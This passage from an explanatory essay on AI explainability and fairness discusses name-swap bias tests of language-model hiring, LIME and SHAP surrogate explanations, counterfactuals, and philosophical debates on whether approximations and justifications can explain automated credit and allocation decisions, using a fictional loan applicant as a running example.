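These versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues combined each kind of name with each kind of wording on 300 CVs. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was statistically detectable, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. Someone who had compared only the original versions might have attributed the whole gap to the name.

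Removing an applicant's name seems to reduce bias more than telling the model to ignore it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese applications, found that deleting the name removed nearly all of an advantage for women. Telling the models to disregard names and gender did not remove it in any of the five models. But a CV can contain other clues to gender or race. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

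Average results can hide what happens to one person. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other Indian surnames. Yet one model gave the same CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked this pair after looking through many results, so chance may explain part of the gap.

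It takes many runs to rule out chance as the reason a single applicant gets different results under different names. Suppose a model would invite Gita in 50% of runs under her own name and in 55% under another. With 20 runs for each name, we would expect 10 invitations and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would need about 1,600 runs for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

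A test of the final decision may also miss the effects of earlier steps. Some employers have one model summarise the CV and another judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that names can change how the first model frames a candidate, which makes the later hiring decision less stable. If we explained only the second model's decision, we would attribute it to phrases in the summary that the applicant never wrote.

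An employer still needs to run the name test even if the model's explanations look good. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a small language model on human rights cases, with and without a measure meant to reduce stereotypes. With the measure, the words that SHAP ranked highest became worse at reproducing the model's predictions in all five repetitions. The measured differences between demographic groups didn't shrink, so the change in the explanations couldn't be used to tell whether the model had become fairer.

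## Does an approximation count as an explanation?

The line that LIME fitted around Ana's application was:

g = 38 + 0.6·(I − 30) − 11·(M − 2)

The approximation correctly shows how another 1,000 euros a year would change Ana's score, but it misdescribes how the lender calculates scores, because the lender's formula also multiplies income by missed payments. People who disagree about whether approximations explain anything often disagree about which of these an explanation has to get right.

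### A perfect copy would replace the model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that if a simple model matched the black box in every case, the lender could use the simple model instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some applicants, and an applicant can't tell whether they are one of them. Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models, such as Felix's points table, for high-stakes decisions.

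The dilemma is a serious problem for surrogates, which predict a score for every applicant, but less so for narrower explanations such as counterfactuals. The lender can run its model with Ana's income set to 50,000 euros and confirm that she would have got the loan. That counterfactual is exactly right, although nobody could use it in place of the model.

Rudin's advice also depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose. Rudin thinks the loss is often small or zero for data in tables with meaningful columns. For example, American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well. The courts therefore gained little accuracy from the secret formula, though another complex model might do better.

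Sometimes we can put an upper limit on the loss in accuracy without knowing which model is better. The linear model and the random forest that Bordt and colleagues trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions. One can be right where the other is wrong only in the remaining 6% of cases, so their accuracy can't differ by more than six percentage points. A gap of that size could still mean hundreds of extra wrong decisions for a large lender.

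In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) support interpretable models where they work, but consider them hard to build for images, free text and long medical records. They assert this without measuring it. They suggest checking whether a few numbers can summarise most of the information in the data. If so, a simple model may do as well as a complex one, although finding the right summary can be difficult.

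An interpretable model also solves only the problem of complexity, not the problem of secrecy. If Felix's lender did not disclose its points table, he would know no more than Ana does.

### Reliable nearby, misleading further away

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogates to scientific models that are reliable within a certain range and can mislead outside it. Newton's laws, for example, are not exactly true, but they work well for bridges. Navigation satellites would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored Einstein's corrections.

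They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model by how they relate to the real thing. For Ana's line, the categories would be:

- **Positive analogies**, which we know to match. The line gives the right score if only Ana's income changes.
- **Negative analogies**, which we know not to match. The line is wrong if her income and her missed payments both change.
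- **Neutral analogies**, which nobody has checked. Without the formula, a person who had sampled only incomes between 28,000 and 32,000 euros wouldn't know whether the line still held at 45,000.

An engineer knows roughly where Newton's laws stop working, but Ana has only the line and can't sort its properties into these categories. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want people who receive an approximation to know what its limits are, which cases it covers and why those cases were chosen. People can then use the approximation to answer their own what-if questions, which can make it more useful than a single explanation.

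Mittelstadt and colleagues see more promise in contrastive explanations for people without technical training. Research in psychology and philosophy suggests that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes, and may then argue about the answer. A counterfactual fits this kind of question and doesn't require an approximation, but it describes only one alternative, which may not be the one the person cares about.

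A counterfactual also doesn't quite answer the contrastive question "Why was I refused rather than approved?" Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this question asks for a fact. For Ana, that fact might be her two missed payments. "With 50,000 euros you would have got the loan" tells her instead what would have led to an approval.

### When is a false model good enough?

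The comparison with science can also support approximations. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. These assumptions are deliberately false, and philosophers of science call them idealisations, but the law still helps explain why the pressure in a sealed tank rises when the gas gets hotter. At ordinary pressures the omitted forces hardly matter, and leaving them out makes it easier to see the factors that do.

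A surrogate can work in the same way. Giving a feature a weight of zero directs attention to the features that make more difference near the person's case. Leaving out applicants very different from Ana can reveal a pattern she can use. On this view, a surrogate can help people understand a decision even though it calculates scores differently from the model and sometimes gets them wrong.

This defence assumes that the surrogate is based on features that affect the model's output. In the divided city, a surrogate based on the district reproduced every score, but the lender's model never used the district. That surrogate isn't an idealisation of the model, because it shows a pattern that the model doesn't follow.

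Even when an approximation uses the right features, an omission can matter for some questions and not others. For example, one version of Ana's lender deducts 15 points from anyone who earns less than 25,000 euros, and a line fitted close to her income leaves this rule out.

| What happens to Ana | Score from the line | Lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| She gets a raise to 32,000 euros | 39.2, refused | 39.2, refused |
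| She has the two missed payments removed as errors but now earns 24,000 euros | 56.4, approved | 39, refused |

Ana doesn't need to know about the deduction if she is thinking about a raise, but the deduction decides the outcome if she corrects her record and also cuts her hours. Leaving it out is therefore harmless only if doing so wouldn't change the answer to the person's question. Ana can't check this herself, so someone who knows the model has to.

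Physicists can measure the pressure in the tank, and they have more accurate equations that show how far off the ideal gas law is. A lender could test a surrogate against its own model in the same way and report the range in which the surrogate is accurate. Without such a test, the comparison with physics shows only that a surrogate could explain a decision.

### Aim for understanding instead

Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true. Páez argues that black boxes make this requirement impossible to meet, since nobody can trace the calculation that led to a decision. Researchers should therefore aim to help people understand the model, which doesn't require every detail to be true. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but it helps people find their way as long as the lines, stations and connections are right.

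Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that surrogates are more like scientific models than like the explanations people give one another. Páez makes the same comparison but sees the resemblance as a strength, because scientists gain real understanding from their models.

Páez defends only some approximations. He distinguishes understanding what something is for from understanding how it works. For example, an alarm clock rings because its owner set it for seven, and also because a circuit closed. According to Páez, methods that only compare inputs with outputs, including LIME, offer the first kind, which is too limited. Patterns in past decisions may not hold for new cases, and it is hard to decide who is to blame for a harmful decision without knowing why the model made it. Páez prefers simple models that give people some idea of how the system works, at least for cases close to their own.

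The objection is convincing when people generalise from a few tested inputs, as the theorems about informativeness also suggest, but less convincing when they ask about a single input. The lender can find out what its model does with an income of 50,000 euros by running it, without understanding how it works inside.

If understanding is the goal, researchers have to test it with the people who will receive the explanations. Páez cites a study in which 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems with different kinds of model. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or rules. Páez considers the study of limited use because all the models were extremely simple.

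### Does an explanation need causes?

Ana's income determines her score through a calculation, not in the way a thrown stone breaks a window. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that we should therefore explain a model's outputs as we explain facts in mathematics. Electrical signals in the lender's computer do cause the number 38 to appear on a screen, but any computer that ran the formula correctly would get the same number. We want to know how the output depends on the input, and counterfactuals can show this without mentioning causes.

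This raises a problem about the direction of explanation. With two missed payments, an income of 50,000 euros gives a score of 50, and a score of 50 implies that income. Software that looks for counterfactuals works backwards, from the score Ana needs to the income that would produce it. Yet her income explains her score, not the other way round. Buijsman answers that a model consists of steps in a fixed order. Any computer needs the income before it can calculate the score, so the explanation has to go from income to score.

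Other mathematical explanations don't depend on such steps. Buijsman cites a theorem that a risk score can't satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at once, except in special cases, such as when both groups have the same average risk. A lender could use the theorem to explain why its score fails to meet at least one of the definitions. LIME couldn't provide this explanation, because the reason doesn't lie in any one applicant's data.

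Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explanations do need causes. Karimi also worked on the causal method that predicted how a raise would affect an applicant's savings. The new paper concerns six questions, from what produces the data to how a decision would have differed with another input. Karimi proves two results about causal models:

- The true causal model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely.
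- Any causal model that differs from the true one gets at least one of the six wrong.

The second result assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The result then follows almost immediately, because a false model that answered all six correctly would give the same answers as the true one, which the assumption rules out. The theorem is therefore about what it takes to answer all six questions, but Ana may have only one question.

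A lender needs only its own formula to tell a loan applicant whether its model would have approved an income of 50,000 euros. To tell her whether a new job at that salary would get her the loan, it also needs to know what else the job would change, such as her length of employment, but it doesn't need a complete causal model of her life. Karimi accepts that the true causal model is an ideal researchers can rarely reach, that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their purpose, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or bias. On that reading, Karimi and Buijsman mostly disagree about which questions an explanation should answer.

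### Fool's gold

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP "fool's gold". They object that these explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced only after the decision, so they often can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or show whether anybody deserves blame. Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where these are suitable. But they accept that such models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine for example, and want organisations to face this openly.

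The first objection is weaker than it seems, because two different explanations can both be true. An explanation isn't false just because it was produced after the decision, and a counterfactual the lender has checked can guide an applicant, provided nothing else changes. The objection about blame is harder to answer, because an approximation of the formula doesn't show why the lender adopted its rules or whether the lender checked their effects.

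### A reason that justifies the decision

If a black box is too useful to give up, Babic and colleagues would give people a justification instead of an explanation. They illustrate the difference with John, who donates blood to find out whether he has a disease. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. A justification needs a normative reason, which is a reason that counts in favour of an action.

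Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but don't give them. They say people should get normative reasons instead, which have to come from humans who weigh benefits, harms and principles. Similarly, an American appeals judge usually asks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound, not what went on in the trial judge's head.

They also argue that people can trust something they don't understand. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials and regulators give them grounds to trust it. Understanding can even reduce trust. If a transparent system for allocating organs gave patients with red sports cars a lower chance of receiving one, people would trust it less once they knew.

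In another example, a computer places Tom, a young Black patient in good health, 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places go to older white patients in poor health, and the other 50 go to young Black patients like Tom. A justification would have to address need, the chance of a successful transplant, expected years of life, and the principle that race must not count. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify this result, unless perhaps the order was random, and even that would be a poor way to distribute organs in normal times.

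But a sensible justification can still rest on false information. Ana's lender might explain that it refuses people who have missed payments because they are less likely to repay. That doesn't justify refusing Ana if she never missed a payment, and to discover the mistake she needs to know which data affected her score. Similarly, nobody can tell whether Tom's race affected his place in the queue without finding out what that place depended on.

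The comparison with judges has the same limit. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals judge would care about motives if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Hidden discrimination by a model is similar, because the official reasons may be sound without having produced the decision. They also acknowledge that organisations can use justifications just to placate people. This risk is real, since people in Henning and Langenbach's experiment found a refusal much fairer when it merely mentioned the applicable regulations.

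### Justifying the whole system

Some unfair decisions are easier to recognise when we look at many together. When the pandemic prevented British students from taking their final school exams, the government assigned grades with an algorithm based on each school's past results and students' rankings within their school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

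In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactuals would have hidden the problem. A student who learned that a higher class ranking would have brought a better grade might have just worked harder. The government explained how it had designed the algorithm to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, and this explanation let people trace the unequal results to officials' choices. They protested, and the head of the exam regulator resigned.

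Pamuk notes that this example involved no machine learning. A different counterfactual might also have helped. If students had learned that the same record would have earned a better grade at a small private school, they would have had good reason to complain. Pamuk's criticism mainly concerns counterfactuals about things people can change, which recourse methods look for.

Pamuk calls the alternative a system-level justification. Officials would have to publicly defend what they told the system to optimise, how they trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The public would judge their answers by political as well as legal standards, for instance in hearings or through protest. This works only if people pay attention and have some way to sanction officials.

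Pamuk also worries that telling people how to change a decision gives the state more power over their lives, though Pamuk accepts that it also increases what they can achieve. If a child protection algorithm rates a family as high-risk, for example, the authorities might tell the parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents can hardly refuse, and they have no way to judge whether the advice makes sense.

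The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued the opposite in 2022, that individuals have a right to explanations because they need them to act for themselves. Without an explanation, the parents would be just as dependent on the authorities and still wouldn't know what to do. An applicant with an error in her file can't wait for a public debate about credit scoring. Even a perfectly justified system makes mistakes about individuals, so justifying the system can't replace explaining individual decisions, although those explanations can't show whether the system should exist.

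### Truth, purpose and the cost of error

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a surrogate is not the model it imitates. Rudin, like Babic and Cohen, wants an explanation to describe what actually produced the decision, while Páez and those who defend idealisations accept one that shows the right pattern within known limits. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Ana would learn just as much from her lender's line if the lender called it a forecast. It would matter far more to her if the lender left out the range in which the line holds.

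The disagreement about the purpose of explanation is more substantial. Vredenburgh is concerned with a person who needs to act, Babic and colleagues with a person who is owed a moral reason, and Pamuk with citizens who want to judge their government. A checked counterfactual can help the person who needs to act, but even a perfectly faithful one would not be a moral reason or a defence of public policy.

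Finally, they differ over whether to worry more about the model's mistakes or the applicants'. Suppose a lender decides on 10,000 applications a year. Its black box gets 900 wrong, and a points table would get 1,000 wrong. The lender refuses 4,000 people and sends each an approximate explanation, which leads one in ten of them to a false conclusion. Switching to the points table and publishing it would cause 100 more wrong decisions but could prevent up to 400 misleading explanations.

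The lender loses money on bad loans, so it has a reason to avoid many of the 100 wrong decisions. It loses nothing when a misleading letter sends somebody looking for a job that won't get them the loan. The black box therefore looks better to the lender than it is for everyone overall. If the lender had to approve everyone who met the terms in its letter, it would have a reason to count the 400 misleading letters too. The balance may be different in medicine, where many patients would accept a worse explanation from a more accurate model if the 100 extra mistakes were missed cancers.
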